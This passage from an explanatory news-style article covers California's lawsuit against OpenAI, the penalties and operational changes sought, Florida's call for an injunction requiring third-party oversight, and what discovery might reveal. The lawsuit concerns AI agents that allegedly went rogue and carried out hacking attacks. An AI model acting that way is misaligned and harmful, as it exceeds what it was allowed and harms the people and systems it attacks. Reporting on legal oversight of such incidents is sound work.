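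The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant, but it could count them differently. The state's more important requests are that OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and that the court order changes in how the company operates. Florida's attorney general has asked for a more drastic remedy, a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware (*California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). If a court agreed, OpenAI would need outside oversight to continue that work, which even the Illinois law does not require.

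A lawsuit can also produce evidence that voluntary evaluators couldn't get. California says in its complaint that OpenAI had answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to a CyberScoop passage in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". The public may never see that accounting if OpenAI and the state settle before trial.
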